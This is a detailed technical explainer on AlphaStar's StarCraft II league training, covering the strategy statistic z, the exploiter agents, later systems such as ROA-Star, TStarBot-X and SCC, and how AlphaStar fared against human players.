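The main text of the *Nature* paper describes training with and without z as applying to agents in general, but the methods section mentions the pseudo-rewards only for the main agents. Huang and colleagues, who reimplemented the system at Tencent, describe a main agent that receives either zero or a z from human data in each game, and two kinds of exploiter that always train without conditioning on z. DeepMind probably did the same, since this description agrees with the methods section, but it is Tencent's interpretation. DI-engine's league code does not settle the question, because its code for the three types of player covers opponents, copies and resets but never refers to a strategy statistic. That program would have to supply z somewhere else.

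If Huang and colleagues are right, the difference between the agents makes sense. A main agent never resets, so it can lose the human strategies it started with over 44 days of training. The penalty for leaving the supervised policy slows this loss, and z counters the loss directly by making the agent follow a particular human's plan in many of its games.

An exploiter needs only one strategy that works. It also has little time to forget the others, because each reset restores the supervised policy, with its mixture of human strategies. A new exploiter therefore starts by playing a variety of strategies, and reinforcement learning then favours whichever does best against its current opponents. As the main agents change, the best strategy may differ from one reset to the next. An exploiter that had to follow a random z would spend most of its short time between resets on strategies other than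 the best attack.

The exploiters' mix of units changed faster, which is consistent with this explanation. But this variety is spread over time and across many networks, so a single exploiter may have only one way to win.

The statistic and the exploiters also train different skills in a main agent. For example, a void ray plan in z makes the agent practise building and using void rays, while a frozen exploiter that attacks with void rays makes it practise defending against them. It needs both, since a player who can stop void ray attacks may still be unable to carry one out.

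PFSP provides another reason for having exploiters alongside z. It uses a single estimated win rate for each opponent, so it can rarely pick an opponent that plays one strong plan among many weak ones. The paper doesn't specify whether a frozen main agent receives a z when it serves as an opponent, but suppose that it does and that it plays ten plans equally often. If the learning agent always beats nine of them and always loses to the tenth, its win rate is 90%, so with p = 2 the opponent's weight is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. An exploiter that always plays the tenth plan beats the learning agent every time, so its weight is 1. PFSP therefore picks the exploiter a hundred times as often as the main agent. Since the main agent uses the tenth plan in only one game in ten, the learning agent faces that plan a thousand times as often from the exploiter.

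### Separate objectives in January 2019

The agents that played TLO and MaNa came from a league without these three fixed types. In its January post, DeepMind explained that each agent had "its own learning objective" to encourage diversity. One agent might have to beat a specific competitor, while another might have to beat a range of competitors "by building more of a particular game unit". Yekun divides such an objective into the probabilities of meeting each opponent and an extra reward for preferences such as unit types.

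DeepMind adapted the objectives during training and created new competitors by branching them from existing ones, so a new agent could inherit strategies that an older one had developed. Early in the league, risky attacks with photon cannons or dark templars did well, but later agents dropped them and instead trained extra workers or sacrificed two oracles to disrupt the opponent's economy. The October league started only from supervised agents, according to DeepMind's later post, and its exploiters repeatedly returned to that starting point.

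A preference for void rays in the January system and a z with void rays in the October system both reward the agent for making void rays. The preference belongs to one agent and lasts for many games, so the network can learn it in its weights. A z applies to a single game, and the next game may reward something else, so the network can earn the reward reliably only if it receives z as an input. A preference also specifies only a unit, while z includes the opening of a human player who went on to make that unit. Finally, someone, or some procedure, must choose which units a preference favours, whereas the contents of z come from choices human players have already made.

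In February 2019, before DeepMind had published the details of either system, Irpan argued that a group of agents suits StarCraft better than a single one. If the best way to play is a mixture of strategies, he thought it seemed much easier to keep a separate agent for each part of the mixture, because a single agent handling all of them might become unstable. He saw no reason for DeepMind to give up the group, which let it use a different agent in every game against a professional. By October, however, DeepMind was using one network for each race. The strategy statistic helped make this possible by letting a single network practise many plans and tell them apart. The league still kept a group of agents, but the exploiters now served only as training partners.

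### What the exploiters added

DeepMind tested the value of exploiters by adding one type at a time, again in Protoss against Protoss on one map. It measured the main agents' Elo rating and the league's relative population performance.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main exploiters and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

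Adding main exploiters to the league gave the main agents a win rate of about 71% against main agents trained without them. Adding league exploiters as well gave a win rate of about 68% against main agents trained with only main exploiters, and about 84% against main agents trained with neither. These win rates are calculated with the Elo formula used in chess, which fits DeepMind's results better than the formula printed in the paper. The paper limits these experiments to 10¹⁰ steps but doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each agent, so the larger leagues may also have used several times as much computation.

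Relative population performance compares two leagues. Each league chooses how often to use each of its players so that the other can exploit it as little as possible, and the measure is the share of games the first league then wins. For example, if player X beats the opposing league's two players in 30% and 60% of games, the opponents will always send the first, so a league with only X scores 30%. Player Y beats the same two opponents in 70% and 10% of games. Y is worse on average, with 40% against X's 45%, but a league that uses Y a third of the time and X otherwise wins 43% of its games against either opponent.

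Adding a fragile specialist, such as an exploiter, can therefore strengthen a league considerably. Part of the rise from 6% to 62% probably comes from counting the exploiters as league members. The Elo column is better evidence that exploiters improved the main agents, because it excludes the exploiters' own strength. The paper defines the measure for any pair of leagues but doesn't identify the opposing league behind these percentages, so they are more useful for ranking the three leagues than as win rates.

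The statistic was probably present in all three leagues, because the league with only main agents has the same rating of 1,540 as the agent with z in the test of human data. The experiment therefore measures what exploiters add to agents that already have z. Together, the two tests cover three of the four possible combinations:

| | Without z | With z |
|---|---|---|
| Without exploiters | 1,400 | 1,540 |
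| With both types of exploiter | not reported | 1,824 |

The missing rating, for a league with exploiters but no z, would show how much z still mattered in a full league. If that league had also reached about 1,820, the exploiters would have made z unnecessary for playing strength. A rating of about 1,680 would mean that z and the exploiters each contribute separately. A much lower rating would mean that the exploiters work well only when the main agents can already play many human strategies. All three outcomes are plausible. Exploiters help only if the main agent can learn to fix the weaknesses they find, and z may keep it using the units it needs to do so. But a league full of specialists might force a main agent to stay versatile without any human plans.

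### Rock-paper-scissors cycles in the full league

DeepMind also estimated how often each player beat each of the others during the 44 days of league training, and counted the cycles, meaning groups of three in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents.

The totals overstate the contrast, because most groups of three include an exploiter. A league of 900 players has about 121 million groups of three. At full speed, three main agents that each add a copy every 2 × 10⁹ steps would produce about 285 players in 44 days, which gives fewer than four million groups of main agents only. By this rough estimate, about 2.6% of groups with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with about 0.005% of groups without one, so a group with an exploiter was still several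 hundred times more likely to do so.

Exploiters' training should produce cycles among them. Each one looks for a strategy that beats its current targets and has little pressure to withstand other attacks, so a cannon rusher may beat an economic player but lose to someone who has prepared for cannons. Newer main agents, by contrast, consistently beat older main agents and the exploiters. The Nash equilibrium of the league also put most of its weight on recent players. Player 40, for example, was created on day 20 and stayed in the equilibrium until newer agents completely dominated it five days later. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that the league did not cycle, and the evidence supports this for the main agents.

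The small number of cycles among the main agents doesn't show whether they followed z. If they did follow it in the games behind these estimates, each win rate is an average over many human plans, so few cycles would appear even if the plans themselves formed cycles. For example, two agents that each choose rock, paper and scissors equally often will tie on average, although the three choices form a cycle. Main agents that ignored z and simply became stronger with one solid style would also show few cycles.

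To find out whether the strategy statistic z affected how an agent played, DeepMind would have had to estimate win rates for each combination of player and statistic. If z made no difference, a main agent would have the same results with a void ray plan as with a stalker plan. If the agent followed z, its results would differ between plans, and cycles hidden by the average win rates might appear among the plans of a single network.

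## Later systems that gave strategy inputs to exploiters

DeepMind's exploiters apparently trained without a strategy statistic, so after every reset each one had to find an attack by itself. Huang and colleagues rebuilt this league at Tencent, trained it for ten days, and found that the exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent. In their improved system, ROA-Star, they gave most exploiters a strategy statistic too.

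### Why exploiters fall behind

Huang's team had the league's models play one another, 100 games per pair, and found that the exploiters' advantage over the main agent shrank as training went on. A newly reset exploiter plays like the supervised policy and has to find a weakness by trial and error among all possible strategies. Its time is limited, and the main agent never resets and keeps improving, so a reset exploiter starts further behind every day.

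A small computing budget makes this worse. Tencent's main exploiters had at most 4 × 10⁸ steps between resets, about ten hours, while DeepMind's had 4 × 10⁹. The decline may therefore have been milder in DeepMind's league, though the evidence is mixed. Han and colleagues examined DeepMind's published win rates and concluded that its main exploiters rarely caught up with the main agents late in training. They also noted that the league exploiters' ratings kept rising, despite resets about every two days. In their own copy of the league, the exploiters fell further and further behind. Giving them as many steps as DeepMind's would have taken more than ten days per reset.

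Exploiters that fall far behind the main agent waste most of a league's computation. Prioritized fictitious self-play rarely picks an opponent that the main agent nearly always beats, so the main agent learns very little from a weak exploiter's frozen copies. In Tencent's league, three of the four training agents were exploiters, and each had as much hardware as the main agent.

### ROA-Star's two new exploiters

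ROA-Star keeps AlphaStar's division into main exploiters, which play the main agent, and league exploiters, which play everyone. It adds a choice about how an exploiter trains, which the system makes at each reset:

1. Throughout training, the system records the main agent's average win rate and execution deviation for each of its 193 statistics.
2. When an exploiter resets, it becomes an ordinary unconditional exploiter with a probability of 20%, an "exploitative" exploiter with 30%, or an "explorative" exploiter with 50%.
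3. An exploitative exploiter copies the main agent's current parameters. It receives one of the roughly 19 statistics with which the main agent wins most.
4. An explorative exploiter starts from the supervised policy. It receives one of the roughly 29 statistics that the main agent carries out worst.
5. Both new types keep their statistic in every game until the next reset.

Suppose the main agent wins often with a void ray plan. It practises that plan in only about one game in 200, because it has 193 plans to cover. An exploitative exploiter starts as a copy of the main agent and plays only that plan. Because z leaves timing and unit control open, the exploiter can improve both, and the main agent then has to defend against a stronger version of its own attack. The penalty for drifting keeps the exploiter close to the copy it started from, instead of pulling it back towards the supervised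 policy's weaker play.

The explorative exploiter looks for plans that the main agent has neglected. A main agent that never builds a Dark Shrine doesn't face that plan in self-play either, so it may not learn to stop the invisible units the building unlocks. The main agent's parameters would be a poor starting point for learning the plan, because training has made it avoid the shrine, while the supervised policy still builds one about as often as humans do. Explorative exploiters also train with the first-mistake reward and the strategy-guided loss, while exploitative ones keep the usual edit-distance reward.

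A main exploiter that keeps one statistic until its next reset gets about twice as much practice with its plan as the main agent gets. League exploiters reset a quarter of the times they add a copy to the league, so they keep a plan for about 8 × 10⁸ steps on average.

However, win rate can be a misleading basis for choosing plans, because the main agent may ignore the statistic it is given and still win. The selection rule for exploitative exploiters doesn't exclude statistics with a high execution deviation, so some of these exploiters may practise a plan that didn't contribute to the main agent's wins.

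### The five-day ablation

Huang and colleagues trained several versions of the system for five days each with equal computing resources. They then had the main agents from all versions, including earlier copies, play 100 games per pair. The worst-case win rate is the final main agent's lowest win rate against any of these opponents.

| Version | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| Reimplemented AlphaStar | 6% |
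| With exploiters that receive random statistics | 12% |
| With opponent prediction and a scouting reward | 19% |
| With exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with both the new exploiters and opponent prediction | 50% |

ROA-Star's 50% is close to the highest possible score because the opponents include copies of the same agent from a few hours earlier. These copies should be nearly as strong as the final agent, so even an agent without weaknesses would win only about half of its games against them.

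The version with random statistics tests whether exploiters need carefully chosen plans. At each reset, its exploiters had an 80% chance of drawing one of the 193 statistics and otherwise trained without one. This helped, but less than the two new types did, and the Elo curves show the same order. However, the gap between 12% and 21% is small for samples of 100 games, and each version was trained only once. The comparison also doesn't isolate the choice of plan, because the exploitative exploiters start from a stronger network and the explorative ones have a different reward and an extra loss.

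Another version used explorative exploiters but no exploitative ones. It had a higher Elo rating than the version with random statistics, and adding exploitative exploiters raised the rating further. Huang and colleagues didn't test exploitative exploiters alone, so it's unclear how much they would achieve.

The new exploiters and opponent prediction also seem to work better together. Separately they raise the worst-case win rate by 15 and 13 points, but together by 44. One plausible reason is that an agent can learn to recognise a hidden Dark Shrine only if some opponent builds one, and that practice against such an opponent helps more when the agent can tell early what it is facing.

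### The ten-day comparison

Huang and colleagues also trained full ROA-Star and the reimplemented AlphaStar for ten days each. This time the opponents were all the models from both leagues, including the exploiters.

| | Reimplemented AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case win rate of the main agent | 1% | 44% |
| Average win rate of the main agent | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

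The AlphaStar agent was more vulnerable than its average win rate suggests. It won 70% of its games overall but lost almost every game against at least one opponent. A human who found that opponent's strategy could repeat it. The last row compares the two leagues as a whole.

To measure variety, Huang's team had each exploiter play 100 games against the same opponent and recorded the average numbers of units and technologies it produced. They converted the distance d between each pair of records into a similarity, e^(−d/3), and calculated the determinant of the matrix of similarities. The determinant is near 0 if any two exploiters are almost identical and near 1 if they all differ greatly. ROA-Star's exploiters scored 0.229 and AlphaStar's 0.002. Some exploiters in ROA-Star's league used proxy strategies, which hide buildings outside the player's base. As a group, the exploiters built much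 more varied armies once most of them had a particular plan to follow, but the scores don't show whether each one followed its plan.

The new exploiters seem to have kept up with the main agent without dominating it. Over ROA-Star's full 50-day run, the main exploiter added 113 frozen copies of itself to the league. It would have added about 110 if it had used its full 4 × 10⁸ steps every time, so it rarely reached the 70% win rate that would have let it finish early. Huang and colleagues likewise describe the main agent as always having evenly matched opponents in its league.

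The comparison with AlphaStar is limited because the baseline is Tencent's own reimplementation, whose main agent trained for ten days and completed about 5% as many steps as DeepMind's. Tencent's and DeepMind's agents never played each other. All the reinforcement learning was on one map, Kairos Junction, with both sides playing Protoss, so the results don't show whether the method would help a league with three races and more varied opponents. The new exploiters would also have helped DeepMind's league less if its larger training budget kept the original exploiters competitive for longer.

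The worst-case win rate also covers only opponents that already existed. A new exploiter trained against the finished ROA-Star agent might find a weakness that no model in either league had found. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran this kind of test in a fighting game, freezing each trained agent and training a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. League training made agents harder to exploit than some simpler methods did, but the new opponent still won about 94% of its games against the league-trained agent. That figure doesn't carry over to StarCraft, which is a very different game, but it shows how much a test against existing models can miss.

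### Six kinds of human game in TStarBot-X

Han and colleagues had met the same problem in 2020, when their copy of AlphaStar's league settled on two early attacks. They built variety into the networks from which exploiters start. After imitation learning, they trained six further versions of their supervised Zerg agent, each on human games with a particular unit, upgrade or strategy:

- hydralisks, ground units that can shoot aircraft;
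- lurkers, which attack from underground;
- mutalisks;
- the Nydus Network, a tunnel that moves an army across the map;
- an upgrade that lets roaches move quickly underground;
- a worker rush, an attack with the player's first workers.

In 100 test games against the built-in Elite opponent, the six networks built clearly different armies.

In TStarBot-X, each "specific exploiter" started from a specialised network and received strategy statistics (z) from the matching group of human games. This was three years before ROA-Star gave a strategy input to exploiters. The exploiter's strategy depended on both its weights and z, and a stronger penalty kept it close to its starting network. It's unclear whether these exploiters were rewarded for following z, because one passage of the paper lists only the reward for winning, while another also includes the pseudo-rewards.

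Han's team also changed how exploiters are reset. When an exploiter's time is up, training continues from an earlier exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the current main agent and has no successor yet. If several qualify, the system picks the one closest to 50% and leaves the others available for later. If none qualifies, training restarts from the supervised network. This gives a promising attack more time to develop without forcing every exploiter along the same path.

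In trials, a simpler rule always continued from the strongest earlier exploiter. This could add several strong exploiters with similar strategies in quick succession, which abruptly changed the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning. ROA-Star's exploitative exploiters could cause the same problem because they all start from the main agent, but they receive different statistics and make up less than a third of resets.

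The full run lasted 57 days, with one main agent and eight exploiters, six of them specialised. On the last day, the main agent won more than half of its games against every earlier model except a few of the newest exploiters. In one-week tests, the varied exploiters made the main agents clearly stronger than those in the copy of AlphaStar's league. The varied exploiters also produced many more kinds of units, upgrades and buildings.

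The strategy statistic has no rules for reacting to an opponent, so Han and colleagues wrote six by hand. One trains the main agent to prepare hydralisks or a flying force after it sees enemy aircraft, and another to make a detector after it sees lurkers. The rules add a training loss that applies only in those situations, so the agent can still learn when to follow them. They made the chosen reactions more common but improved overall results only slightly. A separate change, which kept the main agent close to its version from about 12 hours earlier, improved results more.

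The system won 35 games and lost one against four players of Master and Grandmaster rank. That is a strong result given that it had far less training capacity than DeepMind's, although it played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. The result can't be credited to the exploiters alone, because the final system also included the hand-written rules and the new penalty.

### Branching off the main agent in SCC

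The Beijing company inspir.ai developed StarCraft Commander (SCC) around the same time as TStarBot-X. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that plays Terran and trains in a league with strategy statistics. The team found that as the league grew, exploiters starting from the supervised policy took longer and longer to become useful.

The main agent only partially followed the statistic z it was given. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training on each z, since there were hundreds. The agent's win rate against the same agent playing without a statistic ranged from 35% to 65%, depending on z.

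DeepMind's published results lack this kind of measurement, but the range alone is weaker evidence than it looks because Wang and colleagues don't state how many games they played with each statistic. If they played 100 games with each of 200 equally good statistics, luck alone would spread the measured win rates from about 36% to 64%. With 1,000 games each, luck would spread them only from about 46% to 54%, and a range of 35% to 65% would be strong evidence that z mattered. The team's observation that the agent partly followed its plans doesn't depend on these win rates, but the paper gives no figures for it.

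Agent branching starts a new agent from the current main agent and trains it with both the reward for winning and a reward for following one chosen statistic or a small set of them. For an exploiter, the chosen statistic could be the one with the highest win rate against the unconditional main agent. ROA-Star trains its exploitative exploiters in almost the same way. The main differences are that ROA-Star selects statistics automatically from a running record and adds a second type of exploiter for neglected plans.

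Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the reaper rush. Reapers are fast Terran soldiers that can jump up and down cliffs, and human players often attack with them early in the game. Exploiters rewarded only for winning rarely discovered this attack and carried it out badly when they did. A branched exploiter with a reaper plan learned it well, and the main agent learned to defend against it, even when people used it. Adding an exploiter that specialises in a known human strategy can therefore prepare the main agent for that strategy.

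SCC also used branching to create a main agent. Its league had three:

| Main agent | Started from | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised policy | About 58 days |
| 2 | Supervised policy | Joined about 15 days after the first |
| 3 | Main agent 1, by branching | About 15 days |

All three agents finished more than 1,500 Elo points above the supervised policy. The second caught up with the first in about 15 days without branching, perhaps because it could train against a league that already had strong players. The first two also developed different styles, although they started from the same network. Starting another agent at a different time can therefore produce some of the variety that a strategy input is meant to create.

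In June 2020, SCC beat two professional players, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. One game featured a large force of Vikings, Terran fighters that can land and fight on the ground, which people seldom use this way. The paper reports no experiment without branching, so it does not measure how much branching contributed to these wins.

### Helping exploiters without a plan

An exploiter may be slow because it learns only at the end of a game whether its attack worked. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, addressed this in For Honor, a sword-fighting game made by Ubisoft, without any strategy input. A main exploiter plays against a frozen main agent, and that agent already estimates its own chances at every moment. The team used this estimate as an additional reward:

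reward = R − α γ max Q(s′, a).

R is the ordinary reward for winning or losing, and Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of its future result if it takes action a in the next situation, s′. The discount γ is slightly below 1, and α, which was 0.01 in For Honor, keeps the extra reward small. Throughout the fight, the exploiter earns more for moves that leave the main agent with a poor estimated result.

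In 100 hours of training, this method produced 16 exploiters that beat their main agent in at least 85% of fights, while ordinary exploiter training produced 13. The best main agent trained against the new exploiters beat the best one trained against ordinary exploiters in 80% of 1,000 fights.

Two hand-written exploiter rewards had opposite effects on the main agent. When exploiters earned a reward for landing hits, the resulting main agent won 76% of its fights against the agent trained with ordinary exploiters. When exploiters instead lost reward for being hit, the resulting main agent won only 33%. Since guiding exploiters in one direction can help or hurt, there is reason to guide them in many, as ROA-Star does.

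The main agent's estimate is also least reliable against unfamiliar strategies, where an exploiter most needs it. A StarCraft agent that has rarely faced a cannon rush may estimate that it is winning until the cannons open fire, so the extra reward would do little to encourage the rush. A statistic from a human cannon rusher rewards the first steps regardless of that estimate. The two methods could probably be combined, using the statistic to guide the exploiter's strategy and the estimate to measure its progress.

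### Strategy inputs in 2025 and 2026

Recent StarCraft II projects have used strategy inputs more to let a person or a language model direct an agent than to train opponents. *TacticCraft* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) froze one of DI-star's Zerg networks and attached small trainable modules to the parts that choose actions. The modules take a list of nine numbers, one for each broad style, such as an early zergling attack or a switch to mutalisks, plus one for unclear cases. Language models sorted human build orders into these styles. A person can set this input much more easily than a 20-item build order, but it leaves out the details of the plan.

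The modified agents played worse the longer their modules trained. Their win rate against the built-in level 10 opponent was 81–89% after 1,000 epochs, 27–36% after 5,000 and 14–18% after 7,000. Ma and colleagues attribute the decline to the agents specialising in a style, but they don't measure how closely the agents followed the requested styles, so training could equally have damaged the agents' general play. The printed training objective contains only a penalty for differing from the original network, which the modules would already satisfy at the start because they initially change nothing. Training presumably included another term, such as imitation of the human games, but the effect of the style input is hard to judge without knowing what that term was.

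*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed statistic with a plan that can change during the game. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 writes a plan about once per minute of game time, and a faster model called JEV picks each action from a list of legal ones. The program also enforces parts of the plan directly. For example, if the plan is to save for a second base, the program removes cheaper purchases from the list until there is enough money. AlphaStar could only discourage such a purchase through rewards during training.

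With these plans, JEV-Star won all four of its games against non-cheating built-in opponents, two of them at the highest level. An earlier version without plans failed to beat a much weaker opponent in 20 minutes and never built a second base, but the later version also had other improvements. DeepMind's imitation-trained Protoss network already beat the strongest non-cheating opponent 96% of the time, so JEV-Star is interesting more for its changeable plan than for its strength. The agent still departed from the plan. In one game it ordered a second base with 22 workers, when the plan suggested around 19.

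*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent follows its strategy input in MicroRTS, a research game much simpler than StarCraft II. It trained one network to follow 16 commands about economy, army composition, military posture and workers. During training, the system measured how often the agent met each command's criterion and increased the reward for any command whose success rate fell below 80%. By the end, all 16 success rates were between 75% and 100%.

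The team then froze the network and started every game with the same commands. In mid-game it switched to either a reference set of commands or a set that differed in one command, and compared the results. When the command called for heavy units, every new soldier was heavy, compared with none under the reference command. The command to attack had a 79% success rate in training, but it did not move the army forward in this test. The agent had often met the training criterion by doing what it would have done anyway. Execution deviation can mislead in the same way when z contains a common opening.

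Training with commands also made the agent stronger. Against one opponent that neither agent had met in training, it won 97% of games, while an agent trained without commands won 55%. Against the strongest opponent, the win rates were 34% and 1%. Choosing commands during the game gave no measurable benefit over using a single fixed set for each opponent, so Leenders and colleagues conclude that the gain came from training with commands. Each agent trained only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result shows that a strategy input can improve an agent through more varied practice even when parts of the input don't affect its play.

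*UC-PSRO* (2026) describes a less successful attempt in a simulated battle between swarms. Its training method builds up a population of opponents, somewhat like a league, and gives the policy an input for the commander's intent. Changing the input altered the network's action probabilities but had little effect on behaviour. The swarm never completed its mission under any of the four intents, so the experiment can't show whether longer training would have made the input more effective.

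## Why the strategy input was switched off against human players

AlphaStar's best-known result comes from games against people on Battle.net. Vinyals and colleagues report that the agents for all three races used the unconditional policy in those games.

### The Battle.net test

Blizzard and DeepMind announced the experiment on 10 July 2019, according to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Players on the European server could opt in, and most did. Blizzard explained in its notice to players, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, that AlphaStar would play anonymously because DeepMind wanted to see how it did against people's "usual mix of strategies". The agents did not learn from these games.

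DeepMind tested three versions of each race's agent:

| Version | Training | Games per race | Average standing among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation only | 30 | Top 16% |
| Mid | 27 days in the league | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days in the league | 30 | Top 0.15% |

Battle.net's matchmaking chose the opponents and maps. Blizzard had changed the set of maps a few weeks earlier, so AlphaStar played only on the four old maps that remained.

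DeepMind had trouble keeping the program anonymous because players posted replays of games in which they thought they had met it. DeepMind stopped testing the Mid version while that version's rating was still rising, because it had lost its anonymity after 50 games. For the Final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and calculated the rating itself. It used Blizzard's formula, in which a player rated r beats a player rated q with probability Φ((r − q)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and chose the r that made the actual results most likely. DeepMind checked the method on the last 200 games of the professional player TLO and got 6,334, while Battle.net reported 6,336.

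The final ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all at Grandmaster level. Each is based on only 30 games, which makes it imprecise. An agent that won 20 of 30 games against opponents rated 6,000 would be rated about 6,245, and two more wins would raise that to about 6,354. The 227-point gap between Protoss and Terran therefore amounts to about four more wins.

The Grandmaster result does not show that z could steer the agent, because DeepMind entered no conditional version for comparison. League training did improve play without a plan. From the Supervised to the Final version, the unconditional policy's rating rose by 2,668 points for Protoss, 2,291 for Zerg and 2,101 for Terran. Either skills the network learned while following human plans carried over to games without one, or it played a good share of its training games without one.

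### A fixed plan against a live opponent

The *Nature* paper doesn't explain why DeepMind switched off the input. According to a second-hand summary of the 2020 thesis by David Choi, one of the paper's co-first authors, the reason was that a fixed record of a past game doesn't change in response to the current opponent, so agents that receive one may be diverse without being responsive.

The reasoning fits how z works, because z is set before the opponent has done anything. Choi also writes that StarCraft strategies often depend on a single early observation of the opponent and a guess about what that opponent will do next. The human whose game supplied z was observing a different opponent.

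A simplified game shows the difference between diversity and responsiveness. Suppose there are three plans, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the other. A tie counts as half a win, and opponents never switch plans during a game. An agent that picks its plan at random before each game scores 50%. Another agent also starts at random, but in 40% of games it discovers the opponent's plan in time to switch to the counter, so it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. Both agents use all three plans equally often if their opponents do, so a count of their strategies would not distinguish them.

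A policy conditioned on z still observes the opponent at every step and can depart from the plan in response. But whenever a pseudo-reward is active, departing can reduce that reward, even when it is the right decision.

DeepMind may also have had a simpler reason for switching off the input. Drawing z at random would sometimes give AlphaStar a weak plan. If it always used the best z instead, human opponents could learn to expect that plan.

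Switching off z removes the instruction to stay on a plan, but the agent will react well only if it learned in training what to look for and what to change. Evidence about whether AlphaStar learned this comes from the units it built, people who watched or played against it, and Tencent's attempt to improve it.

### Units before and after league training

Vinyals and colleagues plotted the units that the supervised and final versions of the Protoss network built, with each version playing many games against itself. They write in the caption that the supervised version can build every unit, but they do not say this about the final version. This is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with Liu's finding that AlphaStar's Protoss play against people was monotonous.

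The plots can't show whether either version reacted to its opponent, because they combine many games and don't match each army to the one it faced. Self-play also makes the problem harder to see, because if the agent narrows its choices, its opponent does too, which leaves the agent with less to react to. A better comparison would play each version against several opponents with known, different strategies and check whether its units change.

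### The dispute over scouting

A few days after DeepMind published its paper, a long-time StarCraft viewer argued on the forum LessWrong, in *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, that AlphaStar hardly did the strategic part of real-time strategy. The agent had a few solid openings for each race and carried them out at Grandmaster level with excellent unit control, but it did not seem to adapt much to its opponent. The viewer blamed the training method. A person can reason that an opponent who sees X will do Y, and so choose something else, but an agent in the league stops doing X only after other agents have started doing Y and beaten it many times.

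The viewer thought this hurt Zerg most, since high-level Zerg play depends on scouting and responding. The Zerg agents had settled on early attacks that are easy to stop if the opponent expects them, so the Terran and Protoss agents had never practised against a Zerg opponent that survives into the late game, and they were weaker against human Zerg players. Liu's count of AlphaStar's Zerg games supports the viewer's claim about Zerg openings.

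Another complaint was that in one game, the Terran agent enclosed its own new units with factories. Terran factories can fly, so it could have lifted one out of the way, but instead it destroyed a factory and began rebuilding it before the units could leave. One reader suspected that this was the supervised version, which had never learned from its own mistakes, but another checked the replay and found that it was the Mid version, after 27 days in the league.

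A reader of the post objected to the claim about scouting. AlphaStar did look for approaching armies and moved the right defenders into position, but in StarCraft "scouting" usually means looking at the opponent's buildings to learn what is coming before it is built. At first the reader agreed that AlphaStar didn't scout in this sense. Then Oriol Vinyals and Dario Wünsch (TLO), who both worked on AlphaStar, went on a StarCraft talk show and showed a game in which the agent checked whether its opponent had a lair, the building that gives Zerg players access to more advanced units. The reader then withdrew the claim. Vinyals and Wünsch also acknowledged that AlphaStar was worse at scouting than at other things and that this held back some of its strategies.

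After this exchange, the two sides largely agreed about what AlphaStar did. It scouted some buildings, but less well than it fought or ran its economy. They still disagreed about the cause. The viewer believed that known reinforcement learning methods would need impossibly large resources to produce causal reasoning. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, which training could eventually find. He pointed to the policy network of DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a professional level without searching ahead, even in positions that weren't in its training data. He guessed that a network able to compete with a human would need between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, compared with about 80 million in AlphaStar.

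Other readers answered that the Go network had learned from moves selected by a search, and that StarCraft's hidden information and enormous number of actions rule out that kind of search. Christiano argued that search speeds up learning, perhaps tenfold, without changing what a network can learn. On his view, AlphaStar scouted poorly because of insufficient scale, so its poor scouting isn't evidence of a permanent limit. The games can't show which explanation is right, since both predict poor scouting from a network of AlphaStar's size.

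If AlphaStar scouts poorly, a precaution that works against every opponent is more useful to it. Observers noticed that it trained more workers than it needed, apparently so that a raid on them would do less damage. It spent resources on these extra workers whether or not a raid was coming. By the end of 2020, one reader had looked for this habit in 1,003 games of a top professional league and found no case in which players did it for that reason. Professionals may need this precaution less because they can often see a raid being prepared.

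### The BlizzCon matches

In November 2019, AlphaStar also played people openly at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention. In his thesis, Choi describes these matches as an additional evaluation that took place after the research for the *Nature* paper. He says DeepMind had not published this evaluation.

AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, by four games to one. Serral plays Zerg. In an update to the LessWrong discussion, the viewer who had criticised AlphaStar described the games:

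| AlphaStar's race | Games | Result | How AlphaStar played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3 | 3 wins | Strong economy and several disruptor attacks at once, but gaps between its buildings and sometimes the wrong units for Serral's army |
| Zerg | 1 | 1 win | A polished early attack that narrowly succeeded |
| Terran | 1 | 1 loss | Units suited to stopping an early attack, which it kept building after Serral's late-game army had begun to destroy them |

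The Terran game is the clearest example of an agent that doesn't adapt. By then Serral's units were killing the agent's own, so it no longer had to guess what he was building. More scouting wouldn't have helped, because its difficulty was in responding to those units. According to the viewer, the Terran agent had never needed to counter a late-game Zerg army in the league because its Zerg training partners attacked early.

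According to a reply to that update, a streamer who played AlphaStar at the same event as Serral, also without warming up or using his own equipment, beat it 7–3 and seemed to have worked out its habits by the end. AlphaStar won 7 of its 15 games against the two players. Fifteen games are too few for a rating, but the streamer had ten games to learn what AlphaStar did, while Serral had five. It is unclear from either account whether the agents received a z.

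### Cannon rushes and ROA-Star's model of the opponent

Opponents on Battle.net rarely got the chance to learn AlphaStar's habits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how well people could exploit the agent in repeated games. Even so, Huang and colleagues found replays from that test in which Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They report that AlphaStar was vulnerable to such attacks because it seldom scouted effectively.

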